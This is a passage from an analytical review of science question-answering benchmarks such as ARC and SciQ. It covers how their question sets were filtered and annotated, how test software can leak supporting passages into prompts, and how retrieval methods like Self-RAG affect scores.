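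Both solvers also score each option separately, so questions that require comparing the options are more likely to end up in the Challenge Set. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example of a question asking which of several things has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if one of them is a horse. Borchmann had the language model GPT-4o sort ARC's questions and estimated that 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set are hard to answer without seeing the other options. Many language-model tests also present each option without the others, which widens the gap in difficulty between the two sets.

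Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, later tested a more elaborate filter of this type on four sets of questions about everyday situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. The filter trains many weak classifiers on features taken from a language model and removes the questions that most of them get right. They repeated this with 18 different models. Stronger filtering models generally left questions that were harder for the other models too. But the filtering model's own score fell the most, and the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of filtering model.

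In ARC, this unfairness mainly affected the search-based systems of 2018. Current language models have little in common with programs that look up sentences, so the filter probably distorts comparisons between current models less.

Phang and colleagues also found that their filter kept too many of the questions on which human annotators disagreed. ARC may have a similar problem with faulty questions. If a question's official answer is wrong, a solver that chooses the correct answer counts as having failed, so the question is more likely to end up in the Challenge Set.

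None of this shows whether Challenge questions are harder for children, and the grade table cannot, because every grade's exam contains both easy and hard questions. Difficulty for computers is probably only loosely related to difficulty for children. Davis (2016), in *How to Write Science Questions that Are Easy for People*, repeats his earlier objection that exams written for people miss much of what computers find hard. For example, the roller-skate question cannot be answered by word association, but most nine-year-olds know that wheels get stuck in sand.

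Even much more capable programs are poor at estimating what pupils find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared language models' estimates of difficulty with the results of real test-takers on four exams, none of them ARC. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o averaged 0.40, with 0.55 on SAT mathematics and 0.19 on a medical licensing exam. The filter that produced the Challenge Set did not use data on how many pupils got each question wrong, which would be needed to tell whether the set is harder for pupils.

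## What a pupil or a model must know to answer an ARC question

The filter that divided ARC was not based on what the questions demand. To study this, Clark and colleagues read 100 Challenge questions and sorted them by the knowledge and reasoning each seemed to require. They gave one example of each type but no definitions. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) supplied definitions, which ten annotators used to label 192 Challenge questions. At least three people labelled each question, and they could choose several labels, ranked by importance.

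### Types of knowledge

For the first set of labels, the annotators imagined an ideal source of knowledge and decided what kinds of knowledge a person would need from it to answer the question. The last two columns count the questions on which most annotators, or all of them, ranked the same type of knowledge first.

| Type of knowledge | Example, with its answer | Most | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Which element makes up most of the air we breathe? (nitrogen) | 69 | 28 |
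| Causes and processes | What is the first step in the formation of sedimentary rocks? (erosion) | 33 | 15 |
| Experiments | How do scientists try to stay objective in experiments? (they analyze all results) | 19 | 13 |
| Definitions | What is a worldwide increase in temperature called? (global warming) | 16 | 5 |
| Purpose | What is the main function of the circulatory system? (to transport materials) | 13 | 0 |
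| Calculation | What is the resistance of a device that draws 3 amperes at 24 volts? (8 ohms) | 5 | 2 |
| Physical models | What happens when cold air meets warm, moist air? (rain or snow begins to fall) | 3 | 1 |

The types overlap. "Definitions" covers questions that a pupil can answer by knowing only what a term means, while a basic fact is something a textbook definition might leave out. The two can be hard to tell apart, as can a basic fact about the circulatory system and the system's purpose. Calculation questions need knowledge too. To find the resistance, a pupil has to know that it equals voltage divided by current, and ignore the device's power of 72 watts, which the full question mentions.

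### Types of reasoning

For the second set of labels, the annotators decided what reasoning a competent student with access to Wikipedia would need.

| Type of reasoning | Example, with its answer | Most | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question logic | Which item is not made from a material grown in nature? (a plastic spoon) | 33 | 2 |
| Linguistic matching | Which of these best describes a mineral? (a natural substance that makes up rocks) | 31 | 8 |
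| Explanation | Why can steam be used to cook food? (it can transfer heat to cooler objects) | 22 | 4 |
| Hypothetical | If the Sun were larger, what else would have to be true for life on Earth? (Earth would have to be further away) | 21 | 6 |
| Comparison | What does a red star probably have more of than the Sun? (volume) | 13 | 3 |
| Calculation | The resistance question again | 8 | 3 |
| Multihop | Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it? (luster) | 6 | 0 |
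| Physical models | Where will a sidewalk feel hottest on a warm, clear day? (in direct sunlight) | 3 | 0 |
| Analogy | Which body system resembles the way molecules carry messages inside cells? (the endocrine system) | 1 | 1 |

Question logic covers questions that make no sense without their answer options. Linguistic matching only requires the student to recognise that a sentence in the source means the same as one of the options. Explanation requires extending a single fact to the case in the question, and multihop reasoning requires combining at least two facts.

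Most annotators put multihop reasoning first on only six questions, and they never all put it first on the same question, even though it is often what people mean when they call a question hard. This is partly because the instructions gave every other type precedence over linguistic matching and multihop reasoning, so a question about a larger Sun went under "hypothetical" even if it also needed a chain of facts.

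### How far the annotators agreed

All the annotators put the same knowledge type first on 64 of the 192 questions, but the same reasoning type on only 27. Boratko and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label for a question, and C is the share that would match if everyone picked labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The published values are 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning, and the researchers concluded that agreement on reasoning was no better than chance.

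The second value must be a mistake, because kappa cannot fall below −0.5 with three annotators per question, and the lower limit is closer to zero with more annotators. The same value appears in a companion paper, *An Interface for Annotating Science Questions* (2018).

Kappa can be recomputed from the counts in the two tables, assuming three annotators per question. Every pair of annotators matches when all three agree, and one pair in three matches when only two agree. For knowledge, all three agreed on 64 questions and two agreed on another 94, so the share of matching pairs is P = (64 + 94/3)/192 = 0.497. The agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.235, which gives a kappa of 0.342, the same as the published value. For reasoning, P = (27 + 111/3)/192 = 0.333 and C is about 0.15, which gives a kappa of about 0.2. Agreement on reasoning was therefore weak but above chance. Some of the disagreement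 may only concern the order of the labels, because annotators gave an average of 1.7 reasoning labels per question and kappa counts only the first.

A deeper reason for disagreement is that the right reasoning label can depend on which facts the student finds. Boratko and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another (they change solar energy into chemical energy). A student who finds the sentence "Trees change solar energy into chemical energy" needs only linguistic matching. A student who finds that plants do this, and separately that trees are plants, needs multihop reasoning to combine the two facts.

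A language model answering closed-book can use only the facts it has retained from its training text, and nobody has a list of those. A model that has stored the sentence about trees may answer the redwood question by recall, while one that has stored only the sentence about plants may need a short inference, but both would choose the same option and get the same mark.

### How many facts an answer takes

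In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) wrote out the facts that explain the answers to 1,680 US exam questions for grades 3 to 5. They had set aside about a fifth of their original questions, such as those that needed spatial or mathematical knowledge. Each explanation contains 6.3 facts on average. A second version includes questions from ARC and draws on about 9,000 facts. Its explanations contain 1 to 16 facts, with an average of 6, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

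The number of facts needed to explain an answer depends on what the reader already knows. Jansen and colleagues show this with a question about which characteristic would best help a tree survive a forest fire. The answer is thick bark. A teacher needs only one fact, that bark is a protective covering. A 4th-grader may also need to be told that thicker things resist damage better. For a five-year-old, the explanation takes six facts, including that fire harms trees and that protecting something means preventing harm. An explanation from first principles adds a seventh, that protection helps a living thing survive.

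The explanations in WorldTree aim at a level between that of a five-year-old and first principles. Every sentence has to share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence, so some sentences only connect words, such as "to add means to increase". The average of 6.3 sentences is therefore a poor measure of how many facts a typical pupil must consciously put together.

EntailmentBank, introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), also records how the facts fit together. Trained students built a tree for each of 1,840 randomly chosen ARC questions, taking about 20 minutes per question. Each tree starts from known facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions, and ends with a statement of the correct answer.

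One tree concerns the constellation Leo. *InteGround* (2025), which uses EntailmentBank to test language models, lists its three starting facts, and they combine in two steps:

1. Leo is a kind of constellation, and a constellation contains stars. Therefore Leo contains stars.
2. Leo contains stars, and the Earth's movement around the Sun makes stars appear in different parts of the sky at different times of year. Therefore this movement makes Leo appear in different parts of the sky at different times of year.

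This tree has five statements: three starting facts and two conclusions. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Since each step adds one conclusion, the average answer depends on about 4.4 starting facts. Half the trees have one or two steps, and the rest have between 3 and 17.

Many of the reasoning steps are small. In a sample of 100 questions, about a third required applying a rule of science to a case, such as concluding that rhinoceroses and horses might share an ancestor because they have similar characteristics. Others only require applying a fact about reflective objects to mirrors.

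### Whether models have the facts behind their answers

These collections make it possible to test whether a model can combine facts separately from whether it has them, which a right answer alone doesn't show. Dalvi and colleagues trained the largest version of Google's T5 to build the trees. Even when they gave it exactly the right starting facts, only 35% of its trees matched the students' trees completely. That figure is too low as a measure of valid reasoning, because the same facts can often be arranged in more than one valid way. When people judged a sample of 50 trees, they accepted 58%.

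One of the model's failures was on a question about why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide. The answer is that it helps them find food. The model's input included the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, but its tree left this out and so could not support the conclusion that animals are a source of food for mosquitoes.

The researchers also trained a version that received no facts and had to write every statement in the tree itself. On a sample from a separate set of 300 questions, about 35% of its trees were valid and informative. T5 is an old model, and writing a complete argument is harder than choosing an option, so neither result is a good guide to what current models can do on ARC.

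Later studies have put the collections to other uses. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that answers EntailmentBank questions with WorldTree's facts as evidence, which tests how well the system uses facts it has been given. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) presents a method for extracting a model's general knowledge of a topic as a set of statements, which the researchers then compare with WorldTree. *InteGround* comes closer to testing whether a model knows the component facts, because in one of its tasks the model must supply premises that would prove a given conclusion. But the conclusion already contains the answer, so a model that supplies good premises has shown that it can state the relevant facts, but not that it would have used them to find the answer.

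A more direct test would be to ask the model about each starting fact separately. For the Leo question, that means asking whether Leo is a constellation, whether constellations contain stars, and why stars seem to move over the year. If the model misses one of these but answers the exam question correctly, it has reached the answer some other way. A model that knows all three facts and still chooses the wrong option has probably failed to combine them.

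### Does the Challenge Set measure reasoning and the Easy Set recall?

The evidence does not support a clean division between the Challenge Set as a test of reasoning and the Easy Set as a test of recall. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually assume ARC tests reasoning.

The annotators found plenty of simple knowledge in the Challenge Set, though there was some reason to expect a difference because the search solver had filtered out many questions that a single sentence answers. Most of the annotators agreed on the main type of knowledge for 158 questions, and for 85 of these it was a basic fact or a definition. Such a question can still require reasoning, as the luster question does, but the second most common choice for reasoning was linguistic matching, the type closest to looking up an answer.

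Boratko and colleagues labelled only Challenge questions, so their study cannot show whether Easy questions need less reasoning. EntailmentBank gives a rough answer because its questions are a random sample of ARC, about two thirds of which is the Easy Set. Of its trees, 50% have three or more steps. Even if every Challenge question in the sample had a tree that long, those questions would make up only about 33% of the sample. The other 17% would have to be Easy questions, so at least a quarter of Easy questions have trees with three or more steps. Some of those steps are trivial even for young schoolchildren, but so are some of the steps in the trees for Challenge questions.

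In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), 14 models did little or no better on either part of ARC when they wrote out their steps before answering. This suggests that Challenge questions don't require long chains of reasoning, which writing out steps should help with. On the Challenge Set, GPT-4o scored 95.3% when it answered directly and 96.0% when it wrote out its steps. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, went from 82.6% to 86.0%. By contrast, gains on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, were as large as 66.9 points.

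GPT-4o mini was an exception, as its score on the Challenge Set rose from 82.6% to 93.3%, and GPT-4o had little room to improve. A model may also be able to combine two or three facts without writing out the steps. The results therefore suggest that most Challenge questions don't require long calculations, but they may still require short inferences like the one about Leo.

Kim and colleagues found more support for the view that the Challenge Set tests reasoning. They wrote ten sets of questions with the help of another language model, each meant to test one ability, such as factual recall or analogy. For each ability, they found the parameters in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most to its performance on that set, and set about 1% of the parameters in the relevant layers to zero. They then measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared on other tests:

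impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance score)

Removing parameters linked to analogy and to inferring rules from patterns lowered performance on the Challenge Set the most, while removing those linked to factual recall made little difference.

This is doubtful evidence that the Challenge Set depends little on stored knowledge. The recall questions were deliberately about obscure facts, but school science consists mostly of common facts, which a model may store differently. The same method also produced an odd result for GSM8K, whose arithmetic problems appeared to depend more on factual recall than on quantitative reasoning. The researchers did not test the Easy Set, which might have shown the same pattern.

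## SciQ with and without its supporting passage

A SciQ score can measure reading or stored knowledge, depending on whether the tester puts the supporting passage in the prompt. Welbl and colleagues intended testers to leave the passage out, but the file that Hugging Face's loading program downloads from the Allen Institute includes it for most questions.

The question about radioactive decay can therefore take two forms (with the passage slightly shortened here):

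| Version | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Without the passage | Question: What is the least dangerous radioactive decay? Answer: |
| With the passage | All radioactive decay is dangerous … but alpha decay is the least dangerous. Question: What is the least dangerous radioactive decay? Answer: |

Without the passage, a model asked which kind of radioactive decay is least dangerous must recall the answer or work it out, perhaps from how far each kind of radiation penetrates. With the passage, it only has to find the words "least dangerous" and repeat the name that comes before them. This takes some reading skill but no knowledge of physics, since the model could do the same for an invented kind of decay.

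A system that sees the answer options as well as the passage may hardly need to read. It could choose the option that appears in the passage. This rule gives the correct answer to three of the first four training questions, which Welbl and colleagues print with their passages. "Alpha decay", "coriolis effect" and "mesophilic organisms" each appear in the relevant passage, and none of their distractors do. The fourth passage mentions both exothermic and endothermic changes, so the rule leaves two options. Four questions are too few to estimate how often the rule works, but they show why the researchers expected the passages to give the answers away.

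### The direct-answer version

Welbl and colleagues used the passages to make a second version of SciQ, in which a system gets the question and the passage but no options, and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer the question. This version has 10,481 training questions, 887 validation questions and 884 test questions.

The researchers tried it on BiDAF, the neural reader that later scored near chance on ARC's Challenge Set. After training on SciQ, BiDAF matched the official answer exactly on 66.7% of the test questions. Its average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 75.7 out of 100. For a single answer,

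F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the official answer, and recall is the share of the official answer's words that the system gave. If the official answer is "alpha decay" and the system gives "alpha", precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. This answer scores 0 under exact match.

Both results were within two points of BiDAF's scores on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Even when given the right paragraph, then, a good reading-comprehension system from 2017 missed a third of the exact answers. Adding the answer options makes the task much easier, because the system no longer has to identify where an answer begins and ends.

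Researchers still use SciQ without its options. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) uses its questions in short-answer form to test how well language models write hints. For the human study, the researchers picked 30 questions by hand to ensure that each had one clear answer. Many SciQ questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, the sample question in EvalScope's documentation asks for the name of compounds that can accept electrons. The official answer is "oxidants", but "oxidizing agents" is just as good, and a model can tell which term is expected only from the options or the passage.

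### What the test software puts in the prompt

Many developers test models with ready-made software such as lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI. *Your First Task*, a guide in its documentation, gives SciQ as an example of a multiple-choice test and includes a template that puts the "support" text first, then the question, then "Answer:". The program scores the right answer and the three distractors separately as continuations of this prompt, so the model sees the passage but not the list of options.

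The guide does not say which dataset the template is for, but its field names, such as "support" and "distractor1", match those in SciQ's records. Another page of the documentation, *Task Configuration Reference*, recommends the program's SciQ file as the multiple-choice example. The program therefore almost certainly includes the passage for SciQ by default.

Some questions have no passage to include. The size of the direct-answer version implies that 884 of the 1,000 test questions have one, so under this template a model would answer the other 116 closed-book. Imagine a model that reads perfectly but knows no science. It would get all 884 right and about a quarter of the remaining 116 by luck:

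884 + 116/4 = 913, or 91.3%.

A model that has learned to read English has also picked up some science. But if the test included the passages, a score in the low nineties does not by itself show that the model has stored any of the answers.

EvalScope's template contains only an instruction, the question and the lettered options, without the supporting passage. The published prompt lengths confirm this. Prompts average 323 characters, and the instruction, letters and spacing take up 206 of them, which leaves about 117 for the question and its options. The passage about mesophilic organisms alone is about 390 characters long. EvalScope still tags SciQ as a test of reading comprehension.

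A model's scores from the two programs could differ for reasons other than the passage. The EleutherAI template leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to their text, while EvalScope lists the options and has the model answer with a letter. To measure the effect of the passage, a tester would have to keep everything else the same.

### Which published scores are reading scores

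A SciQ score mainly measures reading if the developers used the EleutherAI template, but published results often omit this detail. LLM Reference, a website that collects test results, lists 92.7% for Apple's OpenELM-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The prompt included no worked examples, and the entry does not record the test software. If Apple used the template with passages, OpenELM-3B scored only slightly higher than the imaginary reader who knows no science.

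*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes its SciQ test more fully. The models got five worked examples and chose among lettered options, but the report does not specify whether the prompt included the passage. Its "Science QA" label for SciQ doesn't settle this, because it labels SQuAD, a reading test, "General QA". The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8%, which could be a reading score or a closed-book one.

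The 2017 scores come from yet another test condition, in which both the search program and the people could look things up. If OpenELM-3B had the passages, its score of 92.7% does not show that it knew more science than those people, who scored 87.8%.

According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), SciQ emphasises recall of facts and basic comprehension of science topics. General descriptions like this do not distinguish scores obtained with the passage from those obtained without it. The dataset mostly tests recall when the passage is withheld and comprehension of a paragraph when it is supplied.

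### Why small models do worse on ARC

Small models can score above 90% on SciQ and still do far worse on ARC. The English–Nepali model described in *Arkios*, for instance, scored at most 73.5% even on ARC's Easy Set. SciQ's supporting passage can explain much of such a gap, because a model may be given the passage when it answers SciQ questions, while ARC questions have no passage and the model usually has to answer them closed-book.

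SciQ is probably easier than ARC even without the passage, because many SciQ questions ask for a short term and are worded almost like a textbook.

The gap between SciQ and ARC scores can be small among larger models. Olmo 3 7B scores 92.8% on SciQ and 89.2% on ARC, averaged over the Easy and Challenge Sets, with lettered options and five worked examples in both cases. The SciQ score is only 3.6 points higher, even though the SciQ prompts may have included passages.

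*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports SciQ scores for ten base models with between 7 and 48 billion parameters. SciQ did little to separate nine of them, which scored between 88.9% and 96.0% although their average scores on mathematics tests ranged from 32.1 to 68.5. The tenth, xLSTM, scored 48.8%. It also did poorly on the report's other multiple-choice tests, so the cause was probably not specific to SciQ.

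### How much the passage helps

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), which tests models on articles in different languages, has a name for the effect of a passage:

context gain = score with the passage − score without it

As the paper points out, the score without the passage can still include lucky answers and ones that rest on cues in the question.

No published study appears to report the context gain of language models on SciQ. For EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, researchers trained a small model (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and a larger one (Llama 3 8B) on datasets that included SciQ both with and without passages. They were testing whether a large model can learn from a small model's imperfect answers, and they did not discuss the difference between the two versions of SciQ.

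Their post contains one hint about how easy the passages make SciQ. The researchers set aside four datasets on which every model scored above 0.999, on a measure where 1 means perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones. SciQ with passages was not among them, so at least one model scored 0.999 or lower on it, even after training on questions with their passages.

Results on other questions give some idea of what to expect. *Language Models as Science Tutors* (2024) compares GPT-4 with Llemma-34B-MathMix, a weaker model with 34 billion parameters, on questions about textbook chapters. These are the scores on questions whose answers are in the chapter:

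| Type of question | Model | Without chapter | With chapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the chapter | GPT-4 | 63.0 | 89.6 | 26.6 |
| Depends on the chapter | Llemma | 40.1 | 60.0 | 19.9 |
| Makes sense without it | GPT-4 | 89.8 | 93.9 | 4.1 |
| Makes sense without it | Llemma | 63.4 | 68.8 | 5.4 |

SciQ's writers had to make each question understandable without its passage, so the last two rows are more comparable to SciQ. The gains in those rows are small, but they could well be larger on SciQ, at least for a model that knows few of the answers, because a phrase is easier to find in one paragraph than in a chapter.

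Llemma, the weaker model, gained slightly more in those two rows, but it also had more points left to gain. GPT-4 was missing 10.2 points without the chapter and recovered 40% of them with it, while Llemma was missing 36.6 and recovered 15%. A small gain from context therefore doesn't show that a model reads poorly. On SciQ, a large model that scores 95% without passages can gain at most five points from them, while a small model that scores 60% could gain up to 40. The passages should therefore raise small models' scores more, making the gap in stored knowledge between small and large models look smaller than it is.

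Scores also depend on which passage the model is given. *NanoKnow* tested small models on SQuAD with the original passages and with passages from the models' training data that also contained the answers. Every model did better with the originals. SciQ supplies the paragraph that a worker used to write the question, and the two often share much of their wording. A reading score on SciQ may therefore overstate how well a model would do with text from an ordinary search.

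Altering the passage could separate reading from recall more directly. If the passage about radioactive decay were changed so that gamma decay was the least dangerous type, a model that relied on the passage would answer "gamma decay", and one that relied on what it had learned in training would answer "alpha decay". With the original passage, both models would answer "alpha decay".

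## Finding evidence for ARC questions in a text corpus

ARC's questions come without supporting passages, so an open-book test has to begin with a search. Clark and colleagues released the ARC Corpus for this purpose together with the questions. It contains 14 million sentences, or 1.4 gigabytes of text, and using it is optional.

To collect the corpus, the researchers listed 80 science topics taught in US elementary and middle schools and wrote about 100 templates for web searches. The topic "celestial phenomena", for example, had two templates, an astronomical term followed by "astronomy" and the same term followed by "astrophysics". Filling these in from a list of 360 terms produced 720 queries. A program sent each query to a major search engine, kept the top few documents, and split their text into sentences. The researchers judged about 75% of a random sample of 805 documents relevant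 to science. They then added an earlier collection of dictionary definitions, science articles from Simple Wikipedia and other science sentences.

Nearly all the words in ARC's questions occur somewhere in the corpus. Only 11 are missing, including "LaKeisha" and "Quickgrow". A corpus can contain a question's words without the facts needed to answer it, so the researchers also looked for text that would help answer a random sample of Challenge questions. They found such text for about 95% of the sample.

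*Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Rewriting with Background Knowledge* (2018) and Boratko and colleagues soon described this figure as the share of questions that can be answered from the corpus. Clark and colleagues had claimed only that the corpus mentions relevant knowledge. They called their analysis informal, did not give the sample size, and warned that a system might also need common sense that is not stated in any sentence.

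Yet plain search over the same corpus scored 20.26% on the Challenge Set, which is below chance. If relevant text exists for most of the questions, the search must be failing to find or use it.

### Why search misses the evidence

One Challenge question asks which factor will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response. The answer is competition for food, and the other options are population size, seasonal temperatures and protection of the environment. Few sentences in the corpus directly connect food with fight or flight, but two sentences together give the answer. One lists competition with livestock among the threats to the markhor, a wild goat, and the other describes how reptiles go into fight-or-flight mode when threatened.

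The search solver cannot use either sentence, because a sentence must share a meaningful word with both the question and the option. The markhor sentence, as the researchers quote it, shares only "competition", which is in the option, and the reptile sentence shares only "fight" and "flight", which are in the question. The word that links the two sentences, "threat", appears in neither the question nor the option, so a search for their words would not favour sentences that contain it.

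A different weakness shows up in a question about what happens to a rocket's mass and weight when it escapes the Earth's gravitational pull. The right option is "The mass will stay the same, but the weight will change." One of the wrong options is "The mass will change, but the weight will stay the same." Both contain exactly the same words, so a search that ignores word order must give them the same score. The corpus does include a sentence explaining that on a trip to the Moon your weight would change but your mass would not. After finding that sentence, a system would still have to interpret it and apply it to a rocket.

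These problems explain why search does no better than guessing, but not why it does worse. Clark and colleagues suspect that the ARC Corpus contains some of the same misleading text as the older web collection, so the solver repeats some of the mistakes it made with that collection.

### Sentences chosen by people

Boratko and colleagues tested how much better a system would do if it were given better sentences. The annotators who labelled Challenge questions by type could also search the ARC Corpus, and they marked the sentences that helped. They could click on an answer option to search for it together with the last sentence of the question, or write their own queries. For one question, an annotator found useful sentences by searching for "metals are solid at room temperatures".

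The researchers then ran DrQA, a neural reader that picks out an answer from a text, on 47 questions. They counted as its answer whichever option overlapped most with the words it picked out. DrQA got 7 of the 47 right (15%) with sentences from a plain search for the question and its options, and 27 right (57%) with the sentences that people had marked.

Chance cannot explain a difference of 20 questions, even in so small a sample. The size of the improvement is less certain, since the 95% range for the second score is about 43% to 70% from sampling error alone. The researchers also do not explain how they chose the 47 questions. If they chose ones for which annotators had found good sentences, the result does not apply to questions without them.

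The annotators also had an advantage over any search program, because they could check the correct answer before searching and then look for facts that supported it. A query like the one about metals already contains a step of the reasoning. The test shows that the corpus held usable evidence for a good number of Challenge questions and that a reading model of the time could use it, but not that an automatic search could find it. DrQA still missed 20 questions when given hand-picked sentences, so search was not the only obstacle.

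### From search to stored knowledge

Scores on the Challenge Set rose without a solution to the search problem. By September 2018 the best was 42.32%, and a year later Clark and colleagues reported 64.6% for one part of Aristo. These are the 2019 scores for Aristo and four of its eight solvers:

| Solver | What it does | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TupleInference | Matches short facts from retrieved sentences to the question | 57.7% | 23.7% |
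| Multee | Judges whether several retrieved texts together imply an option | 64.7% | 37.4% |
| AristoBERT | Gives retrieved sentences, question and option to BERT | 81.8% | 57.6% |
| AristoRoBERTa | Does the same with RoBERTa | 82.9% | 64.6% |
| Full Aristo | Combines all eight solvers | 87.0% | 64.3% |

AristoBERT scores each answer option separately. Its input is up to ten sentences that the search solver found for that option, followed by the question and the option. It then chooses the option with the highest score. Before the test, the researchers trained BERT on about 88,000 reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China, and then on about 9,000 science questions, including ARC's training portions.

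The sentences still came from the same kind of search, but a different model read them. RoBERTa had been pretrained on much more text than BERT, and it scored 7 points higher on the Challenge Set after similar fine-tuning. The full Aristo system, which also included the older solvers, did no better on the Challenge Set than AristoRoBERTa alone. The older solvers did add about 4 points on the Easy Set and about 3 on the 8th-grade Regents exam, where they raised the score from 88.2% to 91.6%. The full system also scored 89.9% on the 4th-grade exam and 83.5% on the 12th-grade one.

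This comparison shows that the pretrained model mattered a great deal, but not how much the retrieved sentences mattered. Measuring their effect would require running AristoRoBERTa on the same questions without them. AristoBERT included a BERT model trained without background sentences, but Clark and colleagues did not report a separate score for it.

Of 30 examined questions that AristoRoBERTa got wrong, 17 had no retrieved sentence that supported the right answer. The solver had good support for the right answer and still chose another in only 4 cases. One of the four asked for the best unit for distances between the Earth and other solar systems. The search had found a sentence about measuring distances to the stars in light-years, but the solver chose astronomical units, which another retrieved sentence gave as the unit for distances within the solar system.

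Clark and colleagues concluded that Aristo nearly always answers correctly if it retrieves suitable knowledge. That may be true, but their sample contains only questions that Aristo got wrong. If the search also failed to find suitable knowledge for many questions that Aristo got right, then Aristo answered those from what it learned in training, and a failed search is a weaker explanation for its mistakes.

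### Retrieved text in a language model's prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is now the usual way to give a language model outside text. A program splits a collection such as Wikipedia into passages and represents each one as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It represents the question in the same way, picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. In the ARC prompts published in *Say Less, Mean More* (2025), the passages come before the question, and the model has to reply with only the letter of its answer.

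Matching by meaning can find a passage that shares few words with the question, but it still favours passages on the same topic. It may therefore miss the markhor sentence, which is about goats.

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, tested several models on the Challenge Set with and without retrieved passages. They also used PopQA, a set of questions about people and things so obscure that their Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. Alpaca in this table is a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions:

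| Model | ARC Challenge, closed-book | ARC Challenge, with passages | Change on ARC | Change on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.8% | 48.0% | +26.2 | +23.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.4% | 26.0% | −3.4 | +31.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 45.0% | 48.0% | +3.0 | +23.1 |
| Alpaca 13B | 54.9% | 57.6% | +2.7 | +21.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 38.4% | 37.9% | −0.5 | +31.8 |
| ChatGPT | 75.3% | 75.3% | 0.0 | +21.5 |

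Retrieved passages raised every model's score on PopQA by more than 20 points. On ARC, the scores of five of the six models changed by 3.4 points or less. These changes may be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 to 2.9 points. Asai and colleagues suggest that simple retrieval is of limited use when a model cannot copy the answer from a passage.

The exception is Llama 2 7B, which gained 26 points. But its closed-book score was below chance and probably far understates its science knowledge. Alpaca 7B comes from the same base model and scored 45.0% closed-book, and general instruction tuning is unlikely to have added much science knowledge. The passages may have helped Llama 2 7B mainly by changing the prompt. With the passages, both models got exactly the same score.

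### Self-RAG and Corrective RAG

Asai and colleagues proposed a more selective method, Self-RAG. They trained Llama 2 to produce special markers along with its answers. One marker indicates whether to retrieve anything. Others rate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the answer, and how useful the answer is. The model writes a candidate answer for each passage, and the program ranks the candidates roughly as follows:

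score = P(answer | question, passage) + relevance + support + 0.5 × usefulness

Each of the last three terms is based on the probability that the model gives to the best possible rating.

On the Challenge Set, Self-RAG scored 67.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 73.1% with the 13-billion one. The smaller model scored 19 points higher than Llama 2 7B with ordinary retrieval, but most of that difference came from training. The training data included questions from OpenBookQA, which are much like ARC's. Llama 2 7B scored 65.8% when it was trained on the same questions and answers without the markers or passages, then given passages during the test. The markers and everything built on them account for at most 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

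*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) added a separate small model that scores each retrieved document for relevance. If at least one document scores high enough, the system keeps the useful parts. If all score very low, it discards them and searches the web instead. Otherwise, it keeps the useful parts and also searches the web. Compared with ordinary retrieval, this raised the Challenge score from 43.4% to 53.7% with Llama 2 7B, and from 53.2% to 68.6% with the model trained for Self-RAG.

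Both comparisons are between two retrieval methods. The closed-book scores in the same results table come from Asai and colleagues, and none is for the model trained for Self-RAG. A system that repairs bad search results could outperform ordinary retrieval just by undoing the harm that bad passages cause.

A later attempt to repeat the work suggests that the correction matters little with a stronger model. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) replaced Llama 2 with Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and Google with Wikipedia. Corrective retrieval scored 85.2% on the Challenge Set and ordinary retrieval scored 84.8%, a difference of about five questions in a single run.

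The relevance check could do little to help because it put 88.3% of ARC questions in the in-between category. Its training questions were about named people and things, and in the few cases Yalavarthi examined, it worked mostly by matching names, which science questions rarely contain. Yalavarthi attributes the high scores to science knowledge already stored in Phi-3-mini. This is plausible, but no closed-book run was done to confirm it. The scoring also counted any reply that contained the right letter or answer text as correct, which can inflate both figures.

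### The same models closed-book

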